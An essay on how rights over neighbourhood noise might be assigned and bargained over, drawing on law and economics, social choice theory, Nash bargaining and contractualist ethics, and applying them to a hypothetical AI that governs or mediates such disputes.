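In both cases, the same panels go on the same wall and Ben hears the same muffled thuds. But the right is worth 130 a month to whichever neighbour holds it, so Ana and Ben have good reason to fight over it. An authority that cared only about joint value could assign it by coin toss.

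Equal shares do not make people equally well off. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes an imaginary society that gives everyone the same amount of money. If that society also lets people make noise, someone who wants to make noise is immediately richer than a hermit who loves silence. Yudkowsky's shares of the Solar System have the same problem. Even if two people each own a six-billionth, someone must decide what may cross between their shares, and that decision makes one of them richer.

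### When the starting right changes the outcome

Coase recognised that bargaining has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other party, negotiating a deal and enforcing it. In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani quotes his complaint that people called a world without these costs "Coasian", when it was the world he had hoped to persuade economists to leave. Suppose transaction costs come to 30 a month for our neighbours. If Ana has the right, a deal would gain them 70 before these costs, so it is still worth making. If Ben has the right, a deal would gain them only 10, so they don't make one and there is no drumming. With these costs, whether there is any drumming depends on who holds the right.

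If the neighbours could not bargain, giving Ana the right would lead to Play and a joint value of 100, while giving it to Ben would lead to Quiet and 160. Galiani concludes that where bargaining cannot work, courts and legislatures should assign rights where they do the least damage, which here means to Ben. But an authority would need both columns of the table to know this, and rights were attractive because they let it manage without that information.

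Bargaining gets harder as more people are involved. Galiani cites a 1981 result by Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen that bargaining can fail among three parties even when it costs nothing. Whatever amount two of them agree to pay the third, the third may be able to break the agreement by offering one of them a better private deal. In a block of flats with thin walls, a dispute could easily involve a dozen parties.

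Wealth matters even when two people can bargain freely. Suppose Ben would want 160 a month to give up his quiet but can spare only 50. If Ana has the right, he needs at least 70 to get the panels, with 60 covering the bill and 10 compensating her for the duller sound. He can't afford that, so she keeps playing without them. If Ben has the right, Ana pays for the panels. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, describes the reverse problem, in which a poor farmer sells a rich factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now.

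*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025), a formal paper that proves one version of the theorem and finds others false, restates a result by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The final allocation of a good is independent of who started with it only if people's utility is the value of the good plus their money, so that getting richer never changes how much they want the good. The table gives Ana and Ben preferences of this kind, but few real people have them, since someone who comes into money may well start to care more about sleep.

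Krier also points to the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Suppose each neighbour doubles the price of whatever they already own. If Ana has the right, she wants 20 instead of 10 for her duller sound. Ben can afford up to 80 after paying for the panels, so they still agree. If Ben has the right, he wants 40 instead of 20 for the remaining noise. Ana has only 30 left after the bill, so they don't agree, though they would have if he had asked for 20. Krier leaves open whether an AI that bargains for someone should correct this tendency or represent it faithfully. If Ben really would feel cheated at 25 a month, he may not be making a mistake.

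### Rights that others can override at a price

So far, whoever holds the right can refuse any offer. Calabresi and Melamed call this protection by a property rule: anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may override the right without the holder's consent if they pay an amount that a court or another public body sets. A rule of inalienability forbids the holder to sell the right. If Ben could not legally sell his quiet, for example, the neighbours would have to accept Quiet and forgo the 10 that the panels could have added.

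In a nuisance dispute between two neighbours, either one can hold the right, and either a property rule or a liability rule can protect it. Calabresi and Melamed noticed that this gives four combinations, although legal writers had discussed only three. The missing one was a right to pollute that the victim can override by paying the polluter.

Suppose Ana may drum if she pays Ben for the damage, and the damage is assessed accurately. Full drumming does him 160 of damage, so paying for it would leave her with −60. With the panels, she pays 60 for them and 20 for the remaining noise, which leaves her with 10 and Ben with 160, so she installs them. Suppose instead that Ben may stop her if he pays her assessed loss. Silence would cost him 100 and leave him with 60. The panels cost him 60, plus 10 to compensate Ana for the duller sound. After the 20 of damage from the remaining noise, he is left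 with 70, so he chooses the panels, and Ana keeps the equivalent of 100.

| Who holds the right | How the other neighbour can get past it | Result | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben buys her consent | Soundproof | 135 | 35 |
| Ana | Ben pays her assessed loss | Soundproof | 100 | 70 |
| Ben | Ana pays his assessed damage | Soundproof | 10 | 160 |
| Ben | Ana buys his consent | Soundproof | 5 | 165 |

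Every row adds up to 170. Under the liability rules, the holder of the right receives just enough to be no worse off, and the other neighbour keeps the whole gain from the panels. The neighbours don't need to negotiate, since one of them can simply pay and act.

When many people hold rights, the main advantage of liability rules is that owners can't block a worthwhile sale by holding out for more money. Calabresi and Melamed imagine 1,000 landowners who each value their plot at $8,000, and a town whose 100,000 citizens would pay an average of $100 each for a park on the site. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million. But if enough owners hold out for a share of the difference, the total asking price rises above $10 million and the park isn't built. A public body can prevent this by setting the price and compelling the sale, but it risks underpaying an owner who is especially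 attached to their land.

### Cement dust and cattle

The best-known case of a court replacing a property rule with a liability rule is the New York Court of Appeals' *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970). Landowners near Albany sued over dirt, smoke and vibration from a large cement plant. New York courts had long stopped any nuisance that did substantial damage, even if stopping it cost the defendant far more than the damage cost the plaintiff. In an earlier case, they had ruled against a pulp mill worth over a million dollars because it did a farmer about $100 of harm a year.

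By that standard, the cement plant had to close. It had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the trial court had put the neighbours' permanent damage at $185,000. The appeal judges ordered the plant to close but said the order would lapse once the company paid permanent damages. The payment would cover all future harm, and later owners of the land could not sue for it. Under the old rule, the neighbours could have demanded many times their loss, because the company would have paid a great deal to stay open.

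Judge Jasen dissented because he thought the court was licensing a continuing wrong for a fee. He also thought that once the company had paid, it would have no reason to reduce the dust. He would have given the company 18 months to fix the problem or close. The majority doubted that one company could develop the technology in that time, and thought the risk of having to pay damages would encourage research.

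In an article published in April 1972, Calabresi and Melamed wrote that their fourth rule did not appear in the cases that scholars of nuisance law read. The Supreme Court of Arizona had imposed something very close to it a month earlier, according to ELR's case summary, *Spur Indus., Inc. v. Del E. Webb Dev. Co* (1972). A developer had built homes near a cattle feedlot, and flies and smells blew into them. The court closed the feedlot as a public nuisance but made the developer pay a reasonable part of the cost of moving it or shutting it down, because the developer had knowingly brought people into a farming area. The feedlot's owner was therefore compensated, unlike the confectioner in *Sturges*, who also had to stop but got nothing for having been there first.

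The fourth rule can also help when the polluter is the poorer side. Calabresi and Melamed describe a factory that burns cheap coal, employs low-paid workers and dirties a wealthy neighbourhood. Banning the smoke or charging the factory for it might put the workers out of work, and letting the factory pollute might leave a problem that better coal could solve cheaply. If the homeowners can make the factory use better coal by paying for it, they get clean air and the workers keep their jobs. By the same reasoning, an authority that thought Ana was much poorer than Ben might choose the row of the table in which she gets 100 and he gets 70.

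### What changes if an AI can assess damage cheaply?

Courts use liability rules sparingly in small disputes, partly because valuing harm is expensive. Nobody would hire experts for a dispute over 160 a month. A governing AI with a microphone in the wall and a record of Ben's sleep could estimate the harm every night at almost no cost. It could also divide a bill among hundreds of people according to how much each benefits, which Calabresi and Melamed thought courts were badly suited to do.

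Assessing damages frequently would answer part of Jasen's objection. The court in *Boomer* fixed one permanent sum, so the company would save nothing on damages by cutting its dust later. An AI could charge the company for each month's actual dust, so any reduction would lower the next bill. Similarly, Ana would pay less if she played more softly or finished early.

The system would also need to consider what the victim could do to avoid the harm. Galiani retells an example of Coase's in which a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory can prevent it with a $90 device, or the neighbours can avoid it for $40. A $100 tax leads the factory to buy the device, even though the neighbours' solution is cheaper. Similarly, if Ben could sleep just as well in a back room, and moving his bed would cost him less than the panels, charging Ana for the full damage would push her toward the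 more expensive solution.

Even if the AI can assess losses easily, it may get them wrong, and errors affect the two liability rules differently. Suppose Ana may drum if she pays damages, and the AI misjudges Ben's losses by the same proportion for Play and Soundproof. She will still choose the panels if the AI's figures are between half and one and a half times the true ones. Drumming at full volume and paying damages is better for her only if the figures are below half the true ones.

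Now suppose Ben may stop Ana's drumming if he compensates her for her loss, and the AI values her drumming at 80 instead of 100 and the loss from her duller sound at 8 instead of 10. Silencing her leaves Ben with 160 − 80 = 80, while the panels leave him with 140 − 60 − 8 = 72, so he silences her. Ana is 20 worse off than if she were fully compensated, and together they are 10 worse off than with the panels. This happens whenever the AI undervalues her losses by more than a ninth. Outsiders can probably judge lost sleep better than the joy of drumming, so the safer rule here is the one that requires an estimate of Ben's losses, though it leaves Ana with 10 rather than 100.

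Even if assessment were perfect, there would still be a case for letting people refuse. Calabresi and Melamed consider a student who asks why a thief should not just pay for what he took. They answer that an official price is only an estimate, so a thief's willingness to pay it does not show that he values the thing more than its owner does. The law therefore punishes thieves by more than the value of the goods, to deter people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like. An AI that could price anything in a second would make this conversion easy, and a rich insomniac could stop every drummer in the city from playing, without their consent, by paying the official price.

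AI would also make ordinary bargaining easier, since personal agents could find each other and negotiate. Calabresi and Melamed's economic test compares the cost of negotiating a price with the cost of having a public body set one. If AI makes both costs trivial, the test gives little guidance, and the choice between them depends more on whether Ben should be able to say no.

### Choices that affect nobody else

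Ana could replace her drums with electronic pads and headphones. Ben would hear nothing, but he might still dislike knowing that she was playing. Calabresi and Melamed call this kind of harm a moralism, and one of their examples is a man who is offended that other people read pornography. Giving each person the final say over private choices like Ana's would keep moralisms out of the decision, but it leads to the paradox that Amartya Sen published in 1970 in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal". Such a rule can conflict with the Pareto principle, which ranks one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it.

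In Sen's example, there are two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which at most one of them will read. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

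Suppose each man has the final say on whether he reads the book or nobody does. Prude prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". Lewd prefers reading it to leaving it unread, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads". The ranking is therefore circular. Whichever outcome the system picks, it either overrides one man's say over his own reading or rejects an outcome they both prefer.

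Sen's theorem shows that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can respect the Pareto principle, give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each, and always avoid such circles. In this example, the circle arises from meddlesome preferences: each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. A governing AI could not assume that its citizens lacked such preferences.

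The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to give up his right and read it himself. Lewd has no reason to give up his, so the circle disappears and "Prude reads" ranks first. Gibbard proved that a suitable rule for waiving rights makes them consistent with the Pareto principle in general. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule protects Prude's right, and he trades it away.

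Sen objected that a bargain in which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not is hard to enforce. Once Lewd has put the book aside, Prude has good reason to only pretend to read it, and Lewd has good reason to borrow it later. A human court would struggle to check whether they kept the agreement. A governing AI might check by tracking Prude's eyes across each page, but it is hard to see how such surveillance would serve liberty. Having a meddlesome preference also doesn't mean a person wants to act on it. Prude may wish that Lewd would read something else and still think it wrong to bargain for it.

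Gibbard also showed that rights can clash even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ana and Ben each have the right to paint their own front door white or green. Ana wants the doors to match, and Ben wants them to differ. Whatever colours the doors are, either Ana or Ben would like to repaint and has the right to do so. A governing AI that tried to respect both wishes in full would never find a final arrangement.

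Robert Nozick replies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights don't belong in a social ranking. On his view, people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. Once Prude has declined the book and Lewd has read it, society has no options left to rank. The door painters could also take turns repainting for ever, and no one would have to decide which pair of colours is best for society.

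Nozick's approach suits an AI that only enforces rights, but it leaves both men with something they like less than an available alternative. Sen would count that as giving up the Pareto principle, which he was willing to do in cases like this one. For reading and headphones the loss seems small, since it comes only from not controlling someone else's life. But Ana's real drums keep Ben awake, so Nozick's theory cannot settle the original dispute until someone has decided whether drumming is hers to choose.

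### Who may set the entitlements?

Calabresi and Melamed asked how far reason alone can settle who should hold a right. They imagined two neighbours, Taney, who likes noise, and Marshall, who likes silence. The two can bargain for free, and we know nothing about their wealth. Neither economic efficiency nor equality gives a reason to favour either of them. Calling silence lovers worthier only restates the preference we were trying to justify. One could argue that making noise for pleasure resembles hitting people for pleasure, which the law forbids, so a right to quiet would be more consistent. Calabresi and Melamed thought this argument had some force, but mainly because simple, similar rules are easier to teach and obey.

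Yudkowsky would leave much of the question to the AI. A benevolent superintelligence, rather than its programmers, would work out whether and how to run the Solar System, using basic moral principles and facts that humans may not yet know. This is plausible for questions that depend on unknown facts, such as whether many separate systems would end in war. But whichever neighbour holds the right to play or to have quiet gains 130 a month at the other's expense, and no further discovery about drums or sleep would show who ought to receive it.

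Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He thinks AI agents can make that choice explicit and easier to renegotiate, but cannot choose for us. He would start from the rights that centuries of court decisions have produced and let democratic politics change them. He admits that democratic institutions are now slow and often captured by special interests, and hopes AI agents will improve them.

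Existing law is a reasonable place to start because people have planned around it. Someone who bought drums, or a flat with thin walls, relied partly on the rules at the time. Krier warns that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy people's incentive to invest, though he would leave matters such as noise limits more flexible. But existing law also preserves past favouritism, and an AI that enforced it perfectly would remove the leniency and neglect that now soften bad rules.

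A weakness of democratic votes is that residents who share Ben's opinion of drummers could outvote Ana on whether she may use headphones as easily as on whether she may play her drums, so a constitution would have to protect some choices from majority vote. The timing of a vote also matters. Residents who vote on evening noise before anyone knows who will live next to whom have to consider both the person making the noise and the neighbor who hears it. Once Ana has unpacked her drums, they will be voting on which of two people they know should get 130 a month.

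## What would count as a fair settlement?

A right strengthens its holder's position before any talks begin. To see what fairness might otherwise require, suppose that neither neighbour has a right, the wall can't take panels, and no money can change hands. Ana and Ben can only divide the nights between drumming and quiet. If they fail to agree, they spend every evening arguing in the hallway, so she doesn't drum, he doesn't sleep, and both get 0.

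### Three ways to divide the nights

If Ana drums on a share *p* of the nights, she gets 100*p* and Ben gets 160(1 − *p*). Their total is 160 − 60*p*, which falls as she drums more, so a rule that maximises the sum gives Ben every night. The rule rests on the moral idea that a gain matters equally whoever receives it, and Ben gains more from each night than Ana does. But Ana gets 0, which is no better for her than arguing in the hallway.

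In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash showed that a few conditions on a bargain lead to another rule, which is to choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. Each person's gain is measured from what they would get without a deal. Here the product is 16,000 × *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half.

A third rule makes the two gains equal. Setting 100*p* = 160(1 − *p*) gives *p* = 160/260, or about 62% of the nights for Ana.

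| Rule | Ana's share of nights | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0% | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Largest product | 50% | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Equal gains | 62% | 61.5 | 61.5 | 123 |

Under the equal-gains rule, neither neighbour should gain more than the other from cooperating. The product rule depends on proportional changes in their gains. Moving from the equal-gains schedule to half and half reduces Ana's gain by 19% but raises Ben's by 30%, so the product of their gains rises. Any further change would reduce one neighbour's gain by at least as large a percentage as it raised the other's.

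Nash's conditions are easy to state in plain words:

- The bargainers never settle for an outcome if another available one is better for both.
- If their positions are mirror images, they gain the same amount.
- Changing the unit in which one person's utility is measured changes nothing.
- Removing options that they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

For the neighbours, the first three conditions are enough. If 50 of Ana's money counts as 1 for her and 80 of Ben's counts as 1 for him, she gets 2*p* and he gets 2(1 − *p*). Their possible gains are then symmetrical, so they must gain equally in these units, which means each gets half the nights. The fourth condition handles lopsided cases. Nash rescales so that the outcome with the largest product gives each person 1, and shows that no available outcome can then total more than 2. He adds imaginary options until the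 whole set is symmetrical, which makes 1 and 1 the answer. The fourth condition then lets him remove those options without changing the answer.

Economists dispute the fourth condition most. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses a different set of conditions to derive a unique rule, which gives each person the same fraction of the best they could have hoped for. When every schedule is available, this rule and Nash's both give each neighbour half the nights. Suppose the landlord then limits drumming to half the nights. Nash's answer stays the same, because half is still allowed. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the best Ana can hope for falls from 100 to 50, so she drums on only a third of the nights, and each neighbour gets two-thirds of their best. The two rules differ on whether an option that Ana would never have obtained can still support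 her claim.

The rules differ more when one person's preference is very strong. If quiet were worth 160,000 to Ben, maximizing the sum would still give him every night, and maximizing the product would still give him half. Equalizing gains would give him only about one night in 1,600, because he would benefit so much from each one. So a rule that sounds generous to the person who gains less from cooperating can be very bad for someone in great need.

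The neighbours can also see which rule suits them, so Ana would argue for equal gains and Ben for the largest sum. They could disagree this way even if both sincerely wanted to be fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) argues that typical methods for training AI agents to cooperate fail in cases like this, where several efficient outcomes exist and the agents have different norms for choosing among them.

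### What happens without a deal?

Most of this disagreement disappears when panels and payments are available. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the two gains, which for a fixed total is largest when they are equal. It therefore gives Ana and Ben the same profit when money measures utility, as it does in the table of their values. Maximizing the sum of the gains also requires the panels, but it doesn't determine who pays. The remaining question is what starting point to measure the gains from.

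Suppose that without a deal, a coin toss would decide between Play and Quiet. Ana can then expect 50 and Ben 80, for a total of 130. The panels raise the total to 170, and splitting the extra 40 equally leaves her with 70 and him with 100. To reach that split, she pays 20 of the bill and he pays 40.

The same rule gives very different results from other disagreement points:

| What happens without a deal | Ana starts at | Ben starts at | Ana ends at | Ben ends at |
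|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana plays until three in the morning | 90 | −40 | 150 | 20 |
| Ana plays in the evening | 100 | 0 | 135 | 35 |
| They argue in the hallway | 0 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| A coin toss decides | 50 | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| Ben gets quiet before every shift | 20 | 128 | 31 | 139 |
| Ben gets quiet every night | 0 | 160 | 5 | 165 |

Ana ends with anything from 5 to 150, although the panels and the equal split are the same in every row. But if they start from the coin toss, even the most unequal split that both could accept would change each neighbour's outcome by only 20.

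The first row shows the effect of bargaining power. Staying up until three would tire Ana and cost her 10, but it would cost Ben another 40. If he believes she would do it, she gains 15 from the threat without carrying it out. Nash's original theory ruled this out by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, which is not true of people who share a wall. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his theory to cases where they can.

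Braithwaite soon applied the theory to two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist who disturb each other's playing, in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). He gave the trumpeter 27 evenings for every 16 that the pianist got, largely because the trumpeter minds less when both play at once and so has less to lose if they fail to agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to use game theory formally on an ethical problem, and he hoped it would transform moral philosophy. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that dividing things according to people's power to threaten has little to do with justice. His objection is convincing if a governing AI uses this method, because the AI could forbid the threat, but it has less force against a mediator, which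 needs the trumpeter to agree.

An authority could set the starting point by need instead. If Ben works four days in five and needs quiet before each shift, Ana would start with one night in five, worth 20 to her. This protects his health if Ana bargains hard, but someone has to decide what counts as a need. It may also count his tiredness twice, since the 160 already reflects how a bad night affects him.

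The coin toss doesn't reward threats or luck with the law, but it gives both neighbours the same chance when one may have more at stake. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If the figures in the table measured the strength of the claims, Ben should have a 62% chance of winning, and the neighbours would end with 55 and 115 after installing the panels. Equal gains gave that same 62% to Ana in the first case without money, because a larger stake is a reason for fewer nights under that rule and for more nights under Broome's.

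### Choosing without knowing which neighbour you are

Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment meant to stop people from arguing for whatever suits them. They choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists what the veil hides, including social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education and psychological dispositions. Behind the veil, Ana would not know whether she was the drummer or the sleeper.

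The veil leads Rawls and Harsanyi to different rules for dividing the nights. Someone with an even chance of being either neighbour would get 80 on average if Ben had every night, 65 if the nights were split half and half, and 61.5 under equal gains. Harsanyi would choose the highest average. Rawls thought people should not gamble on who they will turn out to be and should protect whoever does worst, which here means choosing equal gains and its guaranteed 61.5. The veil removes self-interest from the choice but doesn't determine how much risk an impartial person should take.

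Rawls also meant his principles to govern a society's main institutions, not to settle individual quarrels. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that equal basic liberties come first, and that social and economic inequalities must then benefit the least advantaged most. Scholars disagree about whether private companies belong among those institutions, but a governing AI with legal force would qualify even on the narrowest reading. People behind the veil would therefore choose the AI's rules for all drummers and sleepers, and "worst off" would refer to someone's prospects in life, of which quiet evenings are a small part.

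Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies of which principle people choose for an AI assistant. They analysed 2,101 of their 2,508 participants, excluding those who failed comprehension questions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from separate fields, some much richer than others. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies the participants believed they were people. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the rich fields, or help the players who started with the least. In half of the conditions, participants didn't learn which field was theirs until after they had chosen.

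In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though with only 239 recruits the plausible range was 2.7 to 37.6. The ratios were 2.6 and 2.2 in two larger studies with about 890 recruits each. In one of these, participants steered a figure around a field in real time instead of reading about the harvest. In a fourth study the ratio was 4.5, even though participants were told that their companions were bots. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect, so people apparently need a moral description to reason about as well as a chart of outcomes.

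Afterwards, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, among participants who now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their position. For those who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% and 33% respectively. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This counts against the common view that people behind a veil are only insuring themselves against a bad position.

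The experiment supports Rawls on which of these two principles people choose, but earlier studies had found support for a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and otherwise maximizes the total. The participants in the main studies lived in the United Kingdom, and the harvest bonus was at most £1.50. Anyone could also tell which player was worst off by counting the trees, whereas Ana and Ben could each argue that they were the one worse off.

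### Could anyone reasonably reject the rule?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. His test compares the strongest objection that any one person has to a principle with the strongest objection that any one person has to each alternative, and it requires neither a veil of ignorance nor a table of utilities.

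Ben can object to "people may drum at any hour" because he would lose his sleep night after night, and Ana can object to "nobody may drum at home in the evening" because she would lose her pastime. Both have much weaker objections to "drummers may play if the noise is muffled and the neighbours share the bill", so that principle does best. The test is much less help in deciding whether Ana should pay 20 of the bill or 30.

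Scanlon compares people one at a time. Suppose that 20 other residents each lose 10 from hearing the drums faintly. Their losses total 200, so maximizing the total would mean silencing Ana even if Ben moved out. Scanlon's test compares her 100 with one resident's 10, so it lets her play. This protects individuals from a crowd with minor complaints, but many philosophers think the number of people affected must matter at some point, and a governing AI would often make rules that affect millions of people slightly. Scanlon also counts only objections that people make on their own behalf, so Ben's dislike of drummers as such doesn't count. The test's weak point is the word "reasonably", because two thoughtful people can disagree about whose objection is stronger, and the test has no formula to settle it.

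Contractualists such as Rawls and Scanlon justify principles by the agreement of the people who must live under them. Contractualism has become influential in thinking about AI because it doesn't require people to share a morality. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles.

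Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise the popular aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless" as incomplete, because it gives too little guidance when several people are involved. For example, a system told to be harmless cannot protect Ben's sleep without harming Ana. They also argue that the aim lacks the right kind of justification, because people affected by an AI are owed reasons they could accept. This includes Ben, even if he has never used the AI that plans Ana's practice. In their view, developers should align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces.

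Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that current training methods don't meet this standard. They examined crowdsourced moral judgements, training on people's ratings of responses, and training against a written constitution, and they argue that none of these provides enough evidence or political legitimacy for a controversial answer. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises their argument.

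Even after a fair process, the AI would have to judge how to apply the agreed principles. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) cites findings that in a substantial portion of the data used to train models on human preferences, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either response. If the residents agreed that "neighbours should share the evenings equally", the system would have to decide whether a Friday counts the same as a Monday. Razeghi adds that such judgements appear in the answers a model gives once it is in use, so an audit based on a different set of answers may miss them.

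### Simulating an agreement

People can't hold a convention every time someone drums. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach, and spend more effort on it when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. The cheapest method is to follow an existing rule. A system can also ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or bring those people together to negotiate. In one version of the proposal, the ideal agreement is Nash's, and the system chooses whichever method has the highest expected value of

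product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method

In their example, a town bans noise after 10 pm, but everyone near a New Year's Eve party has been invited and agrees to it. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably stop the party. An AI system that knew about the agreement, and understood that the rule was a rough substitute for such agreements, could let the party continue.

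The formula has a technical problem because its result depends on the units used, while Nash's rule alone gives the same settlement in any units. If the system counted in pence instead of pounds, the product of Ana's and Ben's gains would grow 10,000-fold but the cost only 100-fold, so the system would think much longer about the same dispute. A working version would need to specify the units or measure the benefit in another way.

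Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule. In the easy cases, only the rule-breaker would benefit, and only slightly. In the hard ones, everyone would benefit, including the person the rule protects. For example, the agent might need a protected file belonging to a research collaborator who can't be reached. Models prompted to follow rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models prompted to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. Models told to pick a method first fell in between, and the smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from this instruction.

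The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what a simulated negotiation would produce. High accuracy for that method therefore mainly shows that models can follow the reasoning, and is weak evidence that the collaborator would have agreed. Simulating someone's consent is sensible when they can't be reached, but Ben is next door, so the system could ask him.

The result of a simulated negotiation also depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens when nobody cooperates. If the simulation starts from there, Ana's ability to drum all night gets her better terms, just as it would in a real negotiation. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. Impartial deliberators could ask whether the threat should count at all.

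### Software that computes fair terms

Some fairness rules are already precise enough to run as software. Spliddit, a website that Carnegie Mellon researchers launched in 2014, divided rent among housemates. Each person entered what every room was worth to them, and the software assigned rooms and rents so that nobody would prefer another person's room at that person's rent. Economists call such a division envy-free.

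The same reasoning works for the neighbours if whoever gets control of the evening compensates the other. Suppose Ben gets control and pays Ana *t*. He keeps 160 − *t* and she receives *t*, so he does not envy her as long as *t* is at most 80. In his place she would have 100 − *t*, so she does not envy him as long as *t* is at least 50. Any payment from 50 to 80 is therefore envy-free. If Ana got control, she would envy Ben whenever she paid more than 50, and he would envy her whenever he received less than 80, so no payment would be envy-free. Spliddit's later method chose the envy-free division that gave the most to whoever gained least. Here Ben would pay 80, leaving each neighbour with 80.

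This rule needs no disagreement point, but only because it assumes that both people have an equal claim to the prize. If the law lets Ana drum, she already has 100 and will not accept 80. The rule also requires shares that people could swap. Panels affect both sides of the wall at once, so neither neighbour has a separate share for the other to envy.

Mediator.ai, an online service, applies Nash's rule to written agreements. Its developer explains in *Show HN*, a 2026 launch post, that the rule had seemed to go unused because each party must supply a utility function, which even experts struggle to write for a complicated deal. Language models are bad at estimating utilities directly but good at comparing two drafts. So the service has a model interview each party about their preferences, generates possible agreements, and compares them to estimate how much each is worth to each side. It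 then looks for the draft with the largest product of the parties' gains, and the parties can accept or refuse that draft.

Strength of preference is hard to infer from comparisons. Common scoring methods, like those behind chess ratings, put two options far apart if one of them nearly always wins. Ana would choose Play over Soundproof every time, but the difference is worth only 10 to her, so these methods would exaggerate it. Asking her to choose among gambles would measure the difference better, but few people would want to answer such questions in the middle of a quarrel.

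### Does a proof of fairness survive errors in the estimates?

A proof shows that a settlement is fair if the figures for people's preferences are right. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) describes turning people's values into concrete objectives for AI agents as a central unsolved challenge, and notes that existing systems tend to assume that these values fit into fixed policies. So the figures will often be wrong, and some rules are less sensitive to these errors than others.

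Suppose the system dividing the nights values Ben's quiet at 320 instead of its true value of 160. Nash's rule still gives each neighbour half the nights, because doubling one person's utilities only changes the unit they are measured in. The equal-gains rule now gives Ana 76% of the nights, so the true gains are 76 for her and 38 for him. The largest-sum rule still gives Ben every night, but it would give Ana every night if the system valued his quiet at less than 100.

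Nash's rule is more sensitive to mistakes about what happens without a deal. If Ana could practise at a friend's studio while the dispute continued, and this was worth 20 to her, the rule would give her 60% of the nights. A system that didn't know about the studio would give her 50% and could present a valid proof that this was fair.

A payment meant to be envy-free can cause envy if the estimates behind it are slightly wrong. Ben can pay at most 80 without envying Ana, so if quiet is actually worth 159 to him, he envies her. A payment of 65 would remain envy-free as long as quiet was worth at least 130 to him and at most 130 to her. The division that looks best according to the estimates is therefore the least safe, and a cautious system would aim for the middle of the envy-free range.

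*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes an algorithm that relies less on utility figures. Its mediator learns only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal. Stretching or squeezing a party's utility scale doesn't change the result as long as the order of their preferences stays the same. However, the mediator can't use any rule that depends on how much each party gains, such as one requiring equal gains.

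The right to refuse is another safeguard. Suppose the starting point is again the coin toss, with panels and money, and the system overestimates what the panels are worth to Ben. His payment rises by half the error. With an error of 40, he pays the whole bill and has 80, the same as the coin toss offered him. With a larger error, the deal leaves him worse off than the coin toss. He can refuse it if a mediator proposes it, but not if an authority imposes it with a proof attached.

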